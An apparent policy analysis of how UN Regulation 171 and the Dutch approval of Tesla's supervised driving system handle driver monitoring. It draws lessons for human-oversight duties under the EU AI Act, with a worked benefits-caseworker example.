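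Authorities can share more information through DETA, the database of approval documents, which Germany hosts. In January 2025 the chair of the task force on driver assistance proposed using it to exchange information on DCAS incidents, according to GlobalAutoRegs. That November, WP.29 adopted a guidance document and added an annex on DETA to both the original version and the 01 series, by 41 votes to none each time. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the annex to the original version covers remedial actions as well as incidents. This annex gives guidance, so it may not oblige authorities to report more than before.

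The Regulation 171 procedure was modelled on the one for Regulation 155, which covers cybersecurity. Under Regulation 155, an authority must upload its information at least 14 days before it grants a first approval, and authorities in other countries have 14 days to comment. The summaries of the Regulation 171 annexes mention only incidents and remedial actions, so other countries apparently get no similar chance to comment before approval.

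The database is not yet fully in use. A status report on GlobalAutoRegs lists 41 official contact points but only 23 authorities that have uploaded approvals, and it schedules the adaptations for Regulation 171 for the first quarter of 2027.

### Withdrawing an approval

The authority that granted an approval may withdraw it for non-compliance and must then notify the other countries at once. The usual case would be a production car that doesn't match the approved type, for instance because the factory fits a different camera. The authority may check the manufacturer's production controls at any time and normally does so every two years.

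The regulation also allows approval to be withdrawn for a breach of the validation requirements. These include monitoring after sale, so a manufacturer that stopped sending reports could arguably lose its approval.

An authority cannot withdraw an approval just because of a series of crashes. If the cars match the approved type, it would have to show that the design fails a requirement, such as having means to "appropriately" detect driver disengagement. This is hard to prove because the wording is vague, which also makes approval easier to get.

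Paragraph 7 gives the authority a right to hear what the manufacturer intends to do, but no express power to order a repair. Authorities therefore rely on other laws, such as the EU's general type-approval law, Regulation 2018/858, which allows them to require corrective measures and recalls.

### Approving software updates

Manufacturers can correct many faults without a workshop visit by sending cars new software. An update could also quickly weaken driver monitoring across a whole fleet, for example if a manufacturer made the camera less sensitive in response to complaints about false warnings.

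The approved software has an identification number, and the manufacturer must comply with Regulation 156 on software updates. The manufacturer must also notify the approval authority of every modification to the vehicle type. The authority can then extend the approval, ask for further tests first, or decide with the manufacturer that the modified type needs a new approval.

An update that changes the areas a driver may look at, or the time before a warning, should clearly go through this process, because the approval documents describe how the system monitors disengagement. This is less clear for a retrained neural network, because the documented time limits and areas could stay the same while the network became worse at reading the eyes of drivers with glasses. The regulation doesn't specify a detection test to repeat after such a change. After a significant change, the manufacturer must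 separate the figures from before and after it in its yearly report, but this helps only if those figures measure attention.

### The Autopilot recall

The United States has tried to correct driver monitoring through a recall instead. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars after NHTSA investigated Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system. Tesla conceded in its defect report that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA had analysed crashes, evaluated cars and assessed how they kept drivers engaged. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes and many more with serious injuries.

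The remedy was a software update with stricter controls on Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. According to a description quoted by Teslarati, a news site about Tesla, the update eventually suspends drivers from Autosteer if they repeatedly fail to show "continuous and sustained driving responsibility". This suspension resembles the lockout in Regulation 171.

By the end of 2025, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (98.8 per cent) had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This is an excellent result for a recall, but it measures only whether the software reached the cars.

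In April 2024, NHTSA opened a follow-up investigation, called a recall query, into whether the remedy in Tesla's Autopilot recall worked. Crashes after the update and the agency's own tests of updated cars prompted the investigation, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Tesla autopilot nhtsa investigation recall software fix*, which appears to repost an article from The Verge. Owners had to opt in to some parts of the remedy and could reverse them. The agency also wanted to know why Tesla had left later Autopilot updates out of the recall.

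NHTSA doesn't appear to have announced a result by early December 2026, more than two and a half years later. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that a Democratic member of Congress urged the agency in September to act on misuse of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable supervised system.

In April 2026, NHTSA closed an investigation of a Tesla feature for driving the car remotely, after Tesla released software updates meant to improve how it detects obstacles and blocked cameras, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). Engineers can check such a fix by putting an obstacle in front of the car. A fix to driver monitoring is harder to judge because its success depends on what millions of drivers do.

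### Crash investigations and yearly counts

It takes a long time to tell from crash counts whether a fix to driver monitoring works. Suppose a regulator would expect 10 serious crashes in six months without the fix and counts 5 with it. If crashes occur independently, there would be about a 7 per cent chance of counting 5 or fewer even if the fix did nothing. Crashes might also fall because drivers find the new warnings annoying and use the system less. A regulator could detect that drop in use from the distance figures in a Regulation 171 report, but not from a list of crashes.

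The UN reports also cover events that cause no harm. If automatic stops doubled after an update, an authority could ask why before anyone was hurt. NHTSA can also act without waiting for deaths. It began investigating Full Self-Driving in October 2025 after more than 50 reports of traffic violations. Under Regulation 171, a car that ran a red light without injuring anyone or setting off a safety device wouldn't appear in the mandatory crash reports.

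American investigations are better at explaining why monitoring failed. NHTSA tested the updated Teslas itself, and NTSB investigators compared the Ford monitor's record with images of the driver. In a yearly report, the Philadelphia crash would add one to the count of safety-critical occurrences and nothing to the count of unavailability responses. An authority could learn more by requesting the camera data from every serious crash, but that data would cover only drivers who crashed. Most of the 8,100 unwarned lapses in fleet B would not appear in either system.

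## The Dutch approval of Tesla's supervised driving system

On 10 April 2026, the Dutch approval authority, the RDW, approved a Tesla system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel even in city traffic. Tesla sold it as Full Self-Driving (FSD) Supervised and has since renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving. It is still partial automation, but it does more than Regulation 171 currently allows, so the RDW approved the extra functions under an EU exemption for new technology. On 15 December, EU governments may vote on whether to extend the approval to all 27 member states.

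The RDW examined the system for more than 18 months before approving it. In November 2025, after Tesla publicised its application on X, the RDW announced that Tesla was scheduled to demonstrate in February that the system met the required standards. The RDW granted the approval two months after the scheduled demonstration.

### What needed an exemption

The RDW relied on Article 39 of the EU's general type-approval law, Regulation 2018/858. According to heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands*, Article 39 lets a member state make an exception for technology that the harmonised rules don't yet cover. The manufacturer must show that the technology is at least as safe as the rules require. Until the EU decides, the approval is provisional and valid only in the country that granted it, although other member states may accept it.

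Tesla's documents covered more than 400 requirements under Regulation 171 and the exemptions, according to Electrek (2026). The RDW has not said publicly which functions needed an exemption, but comparing the system's functions with the regulation gives a reasonable indication.

| What the car may do | 01 series | 02 series | Dutch approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive hands-off on highways at up to 130 km/h | Yes | Yes | Yes |
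| Start its own manoeuvres in towns | No | Yes | Yes |
| Drive hands-off in towns and on ordinary rural roads | No | No | Yes |

Tesla could have sought approval for hands-off motorway driving under Regulation 171 alone. It needed an exemption for manoeuvres in towns because the 02 series wasn't in force. Hands-off driving in towns would need an exemption even under the 02 series.

In its April statement, the RDW pointed out that BMW already had an approval for hands-off motorway driving with automated lane changes, and that Ford had used Article 39 for BlueCruise. Both approvals are for motorways, where the driver doesn't have to watch for pedestrians stepping off the kerb. BlueCruise's monitoring failed to detect distracted drivers in the two fatal American crashes, though the European version may differ.

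### How the European version watches the driver

According to the RDW, sensors monitor whether the driver is watching the road and has their hands "available" to take the wheel. If the driver isn't attentive enough, the car gives signals, and the driver has to show that they are paying attention. Drivers who are persistently inattentive temporarily lose access to the system. The RDW said it was neither permitted nor possible to read a newspaper while driving.

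Popa (2026) reports in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that drivers must also complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they first switch the system on. This is stricter than the 01 series, which only requires drivers to confirm that they have read the information.

The check on whether hands are "available" is harder to understand. A driver with empty hands in their lap can take the wheel at once, but one holding a coffee in one hand and a phone in the other can't. To tell them apart, the car would have to recognise the hands or what they are holding. The RDW hasn't explained how the car does this or how often it succeeds.

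The 01 series allows hands-off drivers the most time before the first warning, 5 seconds, at speeds below 60 km/h, presumably because the drafters had motorway queues in mind. Town traffic normally moves at these speeds too, and the next pedestrian may be much less than 5 seconds away. A careful authority would have asked for earlier warnings in towns, but the RDW's statements give no times.

### What the RDW tested

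The RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, from June, is the fullest public account of the approval. The RDW tested the system for more than 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, including in busy urban traffic and extreme weather. It carried out more than 1,000 test runs and used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system in Europe. It also checked how Tesla had collected its data, and RDW data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

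Tesla's figures at the time of approval were similar: 1.6 million kilometres on EU roads, more than 4,500 track test scenarios and more than 13,000 rides with customers on board, according to Electrek.

This is far more testing than Regulation 171's minimum of two successful runs per scenario. But the RDW hasn't published how often the car made a mistake, how often the driver had to intervene, or what share of distracted drivers the monitoring detected.

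The main comparison was between test vehicles with FSD Supervised and recent Teslas without it. If trained testers supervised the first group and ordinary owners drove the second, the comparison would favour the system, because testers are paid to watch the road. The customer ride-alongs don't show how ordinary owners supervise the system if the customers were passengers. Data like this can show how well the car drives under good supervision, but not whether the monitoring keeps an ordinary owner attentive after three months.

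The RDW based its conclusion on safety on driver monitoring. In April it said that continuous, strict monitoring made Tesla's system "safer than other driver assistance systems". By June it had changed the wording to "at least as safe as". The RDW didn't explain the change, but the later wording is easier to defend and closer to the legal test of equivalent safety. Both versions compare the system with other assistance systems, so they don't establish whether a supervised Tesla is safer than a car driven manually.

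### The first months on the road

According to the RDW, nearly 40,000 Teslas equipped with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands by mid-June "without any relevant incidents", a term it didn't define. Each car had covered only about 600 kilometres on average, too little for most drivers to have settled into habits.

The distance is also short compared with how rarely people die on Dutch roads. Assume a rate of five deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, which is roughly right for the country. The expected number of deaths in 24 million kilometres is then

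24 million × 5 ÷ 1 billion = 0.12

There would be about an 89 per cent chance of no deaths if the cars were as dangerous as average, and a 79 per cent chance if they were twice as dangerous. The record is mildly reassuring because a large increase in minor crashes would probably have shown up by then, but it can't show whether serious crashes have become more common.

For now, the RDW requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. In late November it said that it had not needed to intervene over any relevant incident since April, according to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026). Monthly reports would let the authority spot a sudden change much sooner. But if they contain only the items that Regulation 171 lists, they still omit the number of attention warnings.

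### The safety council's questions

Six days after the approval, Mütze of the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) sent the RDW nine questions, which ETSC published as *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). The table compares them with the RDW's statements from April and June.

| What ETSC asked about | What the RDW has stated publicly |
|---|---|
| Evidence of a benefit beyond compulsory systems such as automatic emergency braking | It compared Teslas with and without the system; no results |
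| How the car judges that hands are available, and what it does if they hold a phone | Sensors monitor the hands |
| How accurate the monitoring is, and how hands-off driving affects reaction times | Nothing specific |
| Tests in other member states | The data come from Europe; no countries named |
| Which parts meet the 01 series, and whether the 02 series played a role | No breakdown |
| Supervision after approval | Monthly reports |
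| American investigations of the system | The American and European versions are not comparable |
| Use at night | Tests under a wide range of conditions; night not mentioned |
| Overreliance after days, weeks or months of use | Nothing specific |

ETSC mainly objects to the RDW's claim that correct use of the system makes a positive contribution to road safety. It cited American research from IIHS and its sister institute, which found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. The RDW's claim is also limited to correct use, while the dispute is about what happens when drivers don't use the system correctly.

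The American investigations concern two faults: the car may fail to notice or warn that glare has degraded its cameras, and it has broken traffic laws, for instance by running red lights. ETSC added in a letter to the Commission, *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026), that Dutch users had already posted videos of traffic violations, including a car crossing a solid lane marking.

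The RDW's answer that the versions differ is reasonable for faults like these, since different software may handle a red light differently. It is weaker for overreliance, because if American drivers stop watching a car that rarely errs, Dutch drivers are likely to do the same unless the European monitoring is better at preventing it.

### The dispute over Tesla's statistics

In June, Reuters reported that Tesla had given the RDW and Swedish regulators self-published safety statistics that independent researchers considered misleading. Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers Reuters consulted were critical, according to *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026). Vincent Karremans, the Dutch infrastructure minister, refused to pause or reopen the approval.

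Karremans accepted that one could doubt Tesla's safety claims but said they had played no part in the RDW's assessment (Nieuws.nl, *Karremans zet vraagtekens bij claim Tesla, maar zonder gevolgen*, 2026). The RDW denied that Tesla had misled it (NL Times, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*, 2026).

This defence is plausible, since the RDW says it used different data, from Europe, which it checked itself. But outside researchers could criticise the disputed statistics only because Tesla had published them, and they can't do the same for the data the RDW says it used.

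### The confidential file

According to Popa, the assessment has been confidential since 2024 at Tesla's request. The reason is commercial secrecy. The RDW said that manufacturers give it commercially sensitive information during type approval, so it can't always provide details, but that it tries to be as transparent as the law allows.

There are good reasons to keep some of the file secret. Competitors could learn from Tesla's hazard analysis, and drivers who knew every threshold could look away for just under the limit. These reasons apply much less to summary results. The RDW could publish how many people were in the monitoring tests, what share of long glances the car detected and how quickly drivers took the wheel, without revealing how the software works. The American NTSB published far more than this about Ford's monitor, but only after three people had died.

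Other governments have more information than the public, because Article 39 requires the approving authority to send them a file with the test results. So a vote in favour could rest on good evidence that only the governments and Tesla can check.

Secrecy has also limited what outsiders can learn from American crashes. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Teslas that stopped in live motorway lanes in Florida and Arizona in October 2025 with driver assistance engaged. Other vehicles struck them from behind, and both Tesla drivers died. In its reports to the American regulator, Tesla redacted the crash narrative and the software version as confidential business information.

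Regulation 171 permits a car to stop in a live lane when the driver doesn't respond to warnings. The redacted reports don't show whether the two cars stopped for that reason. Both were 2020 models, with older hardware than the Dutch approval covers.

### The footage of sleeping drivers

Some American Tesla owners show the overreliance that the drafters of Regulation 171 warned about. In September, NBC News reported that it had found 43 videos of owners asleep or otherwise distracted at the wheel, 17 of them posted in 2026, and 13 citations that police had issued to drivers in California. Popa describes how owners defeat the monitoring with sunglasses, doll heads or photographs of themselves propped in front of the cabin camera. One owner, who sleeps while the system drives, told NBC, "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away."

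Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Democratic congressman who called for federal action that month, asked the transportation secretary whether the camera still works when a driver wears sunglasses or covers the lens. He also objected to a message that encourages drivers to "stay focused with FSD" when the car detects that they are drowsy. Assistance may well help drowsy drivers keep their lane, but drowsiness also makes them worse at supervising the system.

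The videos can show that the American monitoring sometimes fails, provided they are genuine and long enough. If a driver sleeps for several minutes with no warnings at all, the monitoring has failed, but a clip of a driver whose eyes are closed for 10 seconds might end just before a warning. The videos can't show how common sleeping is, because people post unusual clips, some may be staged, and nobody knows how many hours of ordinary driving there are for each clip posted.

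The footage is best treated as a list of things to test in the European version, because the software differs and a trick that works in California may fail in the Netherlands. But Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to guard against reasonably foreseeable misuse, and holding a photograph in front of the lens is now foreseeable. So is wearing sunglasses, which the regulation lets manufacturers handle by tracking the driver's head instead of the eyes. If RDW testers tried these methods and the car detected them, the authority could say so without revealing trade secrets.

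One long, genuine video of a driver asleep in a Dutch Tesla would be stronger evidence than all 43 American videos, because a car that followed Regulation 171 would have begun to stop long before the video ended.

### Recognition and the November changes

Popa reports that Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia had accepted the Dutch approval by mid-September without testing the system themselves. Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), announced in June that it was assessing the system's safety, particularly in Finnish conditions. Vimal (2026) reports in *Finland approves Tesla driver assistance system* that the agency recognised the approval in November. Italy followed later that month, bringing the total to twelve member states, including the Netherlands.

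The most visible dispute was over speed. Drivers could set the car to exceed the limit by up to 50 per cent, and in September ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) called on governments to reject this and a second speed function. According to Afonso's *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026), the RDW approved changes requested by Tesla on 3 November, including a 10 per cent cap. In a 50 km/h zone, this lowers the highest setting from 75 to 55 km/h, so a car travels 46 metres instead of 63 if its driver looks away for 3 seconds.

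The same update introduced the new name. The RDW found that the changes did not impair how the system worked and that the approval document needed no amendment, according to the Chinese news report *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (凤凰网, 2026).

A second set of changes, on 16 November, dealt with the driver. *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that drivers must now keep their hands on the wheel above 130 km/h. The 01 series already sets the same speed limit for hands-off driving. Jakobi writes in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that Tesla has also made the attention warnings come earlier, but doesn't say by how much.

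Reuters attributes the changes to pressure from France, Germany and other countries (*France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level*, Claims Journal, 2026). Review by other governments therefore seems to have led to tighter monitoring than the RDW required in April. This is a point in favour of the exemption procedure, since an ordinary UN approval would have taken effect in those countries without a vote.

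### The vote expected on 15 December

The Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles makes the decision, with member states voting on the Commission's draft. The committee had discussed the system at two earlier meetings, but its December agenda is the first to list a possible vote, according to *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026).

According to Jakobi, the Commission wrote in a letter that everyone involved still considered technical changes necessary to resolve safety concerns before an EU-wide release. The Netherlands had submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November, and the 16 November update may already include some of them.

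Several governments have made their positions known, according to Claims Journal, 凤凰网, Jakobi and GoAuto (2026).

| Country | Earlier position | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| France | Opposed the system over speed and monitoring, then announced its own tests in September | Will vote in favour |
| Germany | Objected to the 50 per cent speed margin | Promised support if Tesla changed the name and capped the margin at 10 per cent, which it has done |
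| Italy | Backed EU-wide approval before accepting the system at home | Has recognised the Dutch approval |
| Croatia | Questioned the speed margin | Has recognised the Dutch approval |
| Sweden | Reportedly wanted the speeding function removed | Still assessing its position in June |

France announced its support on 4 December. Its transport ministry has asked Tesla to monitor the system's use in France more closely and to respond promptly to feedback from French drivers. If the vote succeeds, Tesla will decide when to activate the system in France and on which cars, according to Loupia (2026), in *La France votera pour la conduite assistée de Tesla dans l’UE*.

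Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. If all twelve states that allow the system vote for it, France and Germany would bring the total to 14, one short. France, Germany and Italy together have about 47 per cent of the population, so the other supporters would need to represent about 18 per cent. The result is still open, but France's change of position makes approval much more likely.

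If the committee rejects the system, the national approvals lapse after six months. Approval would affect more than Tesla, because Article 40 of the same law would then oblige the Commission to propose matching amendments to Regulation 171, as ETSC pointed out in its letter to the Commission. ETSC objected to taking such a decision in a closed committee, where road safety groups and other outsiders have no formal chance to ask questions. It wanted a vote only after a public debate had produced a consensus.

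The Commission can't change the UN regulation by itself, because the other parties at WP.29 also have to vote. According to ETSC, two of those parties, the United Kingdom and Japan, wanted to pause work on these systems in the spring. ETSC supported a pause to allow time to gather evidence from cars already on European roads.

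## What AI oversight rules could take from the vehicle rules

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also relies on people to catch a machine's mistakes. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare benefit. People must be able to oversee these systems. Unlike Regulation 171, though, the Act doesn't require anyone to check whether the overseer is paying attention.

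### What Articles 14 and 26 require

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the design must enable them to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
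- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- bring the system to a halt in a safe state

Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must also monitor the system, report serious incidents, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

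Article 14 is about what overseers are able to do. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) says the law requires that a human be able to override the system, but not that a human be present. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts this with Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. A clerk who confirms every recommendation without reading it takes part in each decision but doesn't oversee the system effectively. Someone who monitors the whole process and steps in when necessary may protect people better.

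However, a reviewer's ability to intervene is harder to inspect than the presence of a stop button, because an inspector cannot easily confirm that a tired reviewer would notice a reason to press it.

### The new timetable

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. A law adopted in July, Regulation 2026/1744, postponed them. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives these dates:

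| Type of system | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in certain regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A private employer's hiring tool that is already in use by December 2027 is exempt from these duties until someone significantly changes its design. A benefits office that starts using a new system in November 2027 may have until August 2030 to comply, while one that starts a month later must comply immediately.

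### What counts as proof

The delay gives the EU's standardisation committee time to publish standards on how to comply, according to Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog. On 7 August 2026, Germany's standards body, DIN, published the draft standard on human oversight, part of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), for public enquiry until 7 October.

DIN's table of contents for the draft lists clauses on several subjects that the vehicle rules also cover, including the reaction timeframe, overload, interventions triggered by alerts, and the transition to a safe state. It also lists a clause headed "Testing for automation bias". That clause shares a page with the clause on awareness and the start of the next topic, so it is very unlikely to set out a method as detailed as the one in the EU's drowsiness rule.

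The European Commission has so far concentrated on which systems count as high-risk. It published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May and plans further guidelines on the requirements themselves. The amended Act requires these to cover Articles 14 and 26. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, already has a non-binding guideline on Article 14.

Until there is an agreed test, organisations mostly offer documents as evidence. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies often point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers recruiters a much more thorough list of questions, including whether the interface reduces automation bias and how overseers are trained to interpret explanations. But a company could describe its interface and training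 in detail without testing whether its reviewers catch errors.

Logs have a similar weakness. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record can satisfy the duty to keep logs and still fail to show that effective oversight was possible. For example, an entry might show that an employee approved a refusal at 14:03, but not whether they had seen the evidence against it.

### How the Act reaches vehicles

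Articles 14 and 26 don't apply directly to cars. The Act lists vehicle type-approval law in Section B of Annex I, and only a few of the Act's articles apply to the product laws in that section. In July the EU moved machinery into the same section.

The Act affects vehicles by amending vehicle law. The European Commission's *Article 107* page shows an addition to the type-approval law, Regulation 2018/858. Under this addition, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "into account" when it adopts certain delegated acts (detailed rules made under that law) on AI safety components. The European Commission's *Article 109* page shows a similar addition to Regulation 2019/2144, in an article on automated vehicles, so this one does not seem to cover partial automation.

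This link is weak because the Commission could take Article 14 into account and still leave a vehicle rule unchanged. Article 26 isn't among the requirements it must consider, which makes some sense because a private driver has no employer to train them. The monitoring rules also come from a UN regulation that the Commission can't amend alone. Even the vote on Tesla's system seems to fall outside Article 107, since the exemption for new technology is in a different article of the type-approval law.

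Manufacturers probably can't avoid the link by calling partial automation a convenience feature. The amended Act excludes AI used solely for convenience from the definition of a safety component, but it includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, as a steering error plainly could.

A new Article 60a may be more useful. It lets member states allow real-world trials to check whether AI in products such as vehicles meets Articles 8 to 15. A country could use such a trial to study whether ordinary drivers can effectively oversee partial automation, as Article 14 would require.

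### Comparing the rules clause by clause

| Vehicle rules | AI Act | Related clause in the draft standard |
|---|---|---|
| A measurable sign of disengagement | No equivalent | Testing for automation bias |
| Escalating warnings with time limits | No equivalent | Reaction timeframe; alert-triggered intervention |
| An automatic stop if the driver doesn't respond | A person must be able to stop the system, but it need not stop by itself | Safe state transition |
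| Lockout after repeated inattention | No equivalent for the overseer; the deployer must suspend a system that presents a risk | Review of oversight assignments |
| Evidence assessed by an authority before sale | Technical documentation, usually assessed by the provider itself | Technical documentation |
| Reports of crashes and yearly figures | Reports of serious incidents and a plan for monitoring after sale | No separate clause |

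A stop button works only if the overseer is attentive enough to press it, whereas Regulation 171 requires the car to stop automatically when the driver has failed to respond.

The Act comes closest to an automatic stop in its rules on remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, so an unreviewed match should lead to no action. The draft standard has clauses on technically preventing unreviewed results and on keeping reviewers independent. But EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

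Providers could build similar limits into other systems. A recital of the Act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, recommends, where appropriate, built-in constraints that the system can't override. For example, a benefits system might be unable to send a refusal until a person has reviewed it.

Deployers could also apply the duty to suspend a system when human oversight fails. A deployer that knows its overseers routinely miss harmful errors arguably has reason to think that the system presents a risk, even if the software hasn't changed. The vehicle rules are clearer because they specify which failures lead to a lockout.

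The vehicle rules are stronger than the AI rules before a product is sold. A carmaker has to satisfy an approval authority, even though the audit has no pass mark for driver monitoring. Providers of AI systems for hiring, credit and benefits generally assess their own compliance, without an outside body.

The Act's incident reporting is broader than Regulation 171's in one respect. A serious incident can include a breach of fundamental rights, so a provider may have to report unlawful benefit refusals that injured nobody. The provider normally has 15 days to report, while Regulation 171 requires notice only "as soon as practical". However, the Act doesn't require a yearly count of how often overseers failed to respond. The Commission could include such a count in the template for providers' monitoring plans, which it must publish by 2 September 2027 as part of its guidance on monitoring after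 sale.

### Example: a caseworker reviewing benefit decisions

Suppose an AI system recommends whether to grant, refuse or reduce a welfare benefit, and a caseworker confirms or changes each recommendation. The caseworker handles 60 cases in a seven-hour day, or one every 7 minutes. All the figures in this example are invented. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, the caseworker's involvement wouldn't take the system outside the high-risk rules.

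**What to monitor.** The office could easily record how long each case stays open and whether the caseworker looks at the applicant's documents. But a caseworker can keep a case open and look at the documents without thinking about them, just as a driver can keep a hand on the wheel without paying attention to the road.

The share of recommendations that caseworkers override sounds more informative, but it can be just as misleading. Suppose two offices each review 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong:

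| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 40 | 5 |
| Right recommendations changed to wrong ones | 10 | 45 |
| **Total overrides** | **50** | **50** |
| Wrong decisions after review | 20 | 90 |

Both offices override 5 per cent of recommendations, but review removes more than half of the errors in office A and leaves applicants in office B worse off than if nobody had checked.

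If all mistakes are equally harmful, review helps only when

E × h > C × f

where E is the number of wrong recommendations, h the share of them that reviewers correct, C the number of right recommendations, and f the share of those that reviewers spoil. With 50 errors in 1,000, caseworkers who correct 60 per cent of them remove 30 mistakes, so they must spoil fewer than 30 of the 950 right recommendations (3.2 per cent). If a better system makes only 10 errors, they remove 6 and must spoil fewer than 6 of 990 (0.6 per cent). As the system improves, a reviewer has to be more careful to add anything.

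The office could measure h directly by adding test cases where it knows the right answer and the recommendation is wrong. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that baggage screeners check. One test case a day would give each caseworker about 20 a month. If a caseworker catches 12, the observed rate is 60 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 36 to 81 per cent, which is too wide to judge one person's performance. Thirty caseworkers would produce 600 results, enough to estimate the office's overall rate to within about 4 percentage points if the results are independent.

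The office would also need test cases with right recommendations to measure f. Otherwise, caseworkers could do well by rejecting everything.

**What would trigger a warning.** The office could count cases instead of seconds:

1. If a caseworker confirms five refusals in a row without opening the documents, the screen lists the unread ones.
2. If this continues, the system hides its recommendations until the caseworker has entered a provisional decision.
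3. If the caseworker then misses several test cases, a colleague reviews their recent decisions and a supervisor checks whether their workload is too high.

As in a car, the office could lock the caseworker out of the automated assistance and let them decide cases unaided. If each case then takes 20 minutes, they handle 21 a day instead of 60, and 39 applicants have to wait.

The safe state would depend on the decision. If the system recommends reducing a benefit, the office can keep paying the current amount until someone reviews the case. A new claim has no equally safe default. Delay could leave the applicant unable to pay rent, and a provisional payment could put them in debt if they turn out not to be entitled to it.

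### Where the analogy fails

A driver may have 3 seconds to avoid a stationary car, but a benefits office may have days before a payment changes, and can correct some mistakes afterwards. The office can therefore check a sample of completed decisions instead of watching caseworkers as they work. The draft standard accepts retrospective review as one type of oversight. Real-time monitoring matters more when an AI system acts too quickly or irreversibly for people to correct it later, though the draft also has a clause for cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible.

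Tracking a caseworker's gaze would also reveal very little about their judgement. On the Volvo test track, drivers who were looking at an obstacle failed to act. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a randomised study of 40 clinicians who diagnosed a torn knee ligament from MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. The clinicians were presumably looking at the scans, so an eye tracker would not have detected the problem.

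A caseworker also has less control over the conditions of the task than a driver does. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes four requirements, drawn from earlier work, for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The caseworker must be able to change the decision, understand enough to judge it, stay able to act on that judgement, and want to get the decision right. An employer that allows 7 minutes for a case that needs 20 undermines the caseworker's understanding, and perhaps their self-control too. If the software then warns the caseworker about carelessness, the caseworker takes the blame for a staffing problem. The office's results should therefore count against the deployer first.

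Employees could reasonably object to a camera that follows their eyes all day, because it would be intrusive and a manager might use its data to discipline them. The Act bans AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) points out that the Act allows systems to infer physical states such as fatigue, but that fatigue may be a symptom of depression. AI that monitors and evaluates employees' performance also counts as high-risk, so a tool that monitored the overseer would itself require human oversight.

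Test cases are less intrusive because they record decisions rather than faces. Managers could still use them to rank employees on weak evidence, so an office might publish only team results and use individual results for training.

### Proposals to require evidence

The policy scholar Ben Green made an influential case for testing oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He reviewed research on how people use algorithmic advice and found that they often follow bad recommendations and reject good ones. In one study, London police judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention.

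Green found little support for the usual remedies either. Training reduced automation bias but didn't eliminate it, and explanations could make people trust wrong recommendations more. Green thought some designs were worth further study, such as asking people for a preliminary decision before showing them the algorithm's suggestion, as in the second step of the benefits example.

According to Green, ineffective oversight can do harm because it makes a flawed system appear safe and shifts blame to the person using it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man based on a facial recognition match, the police chief and the technology companies blamed the investigators, much as a carmaker can blame the driver.

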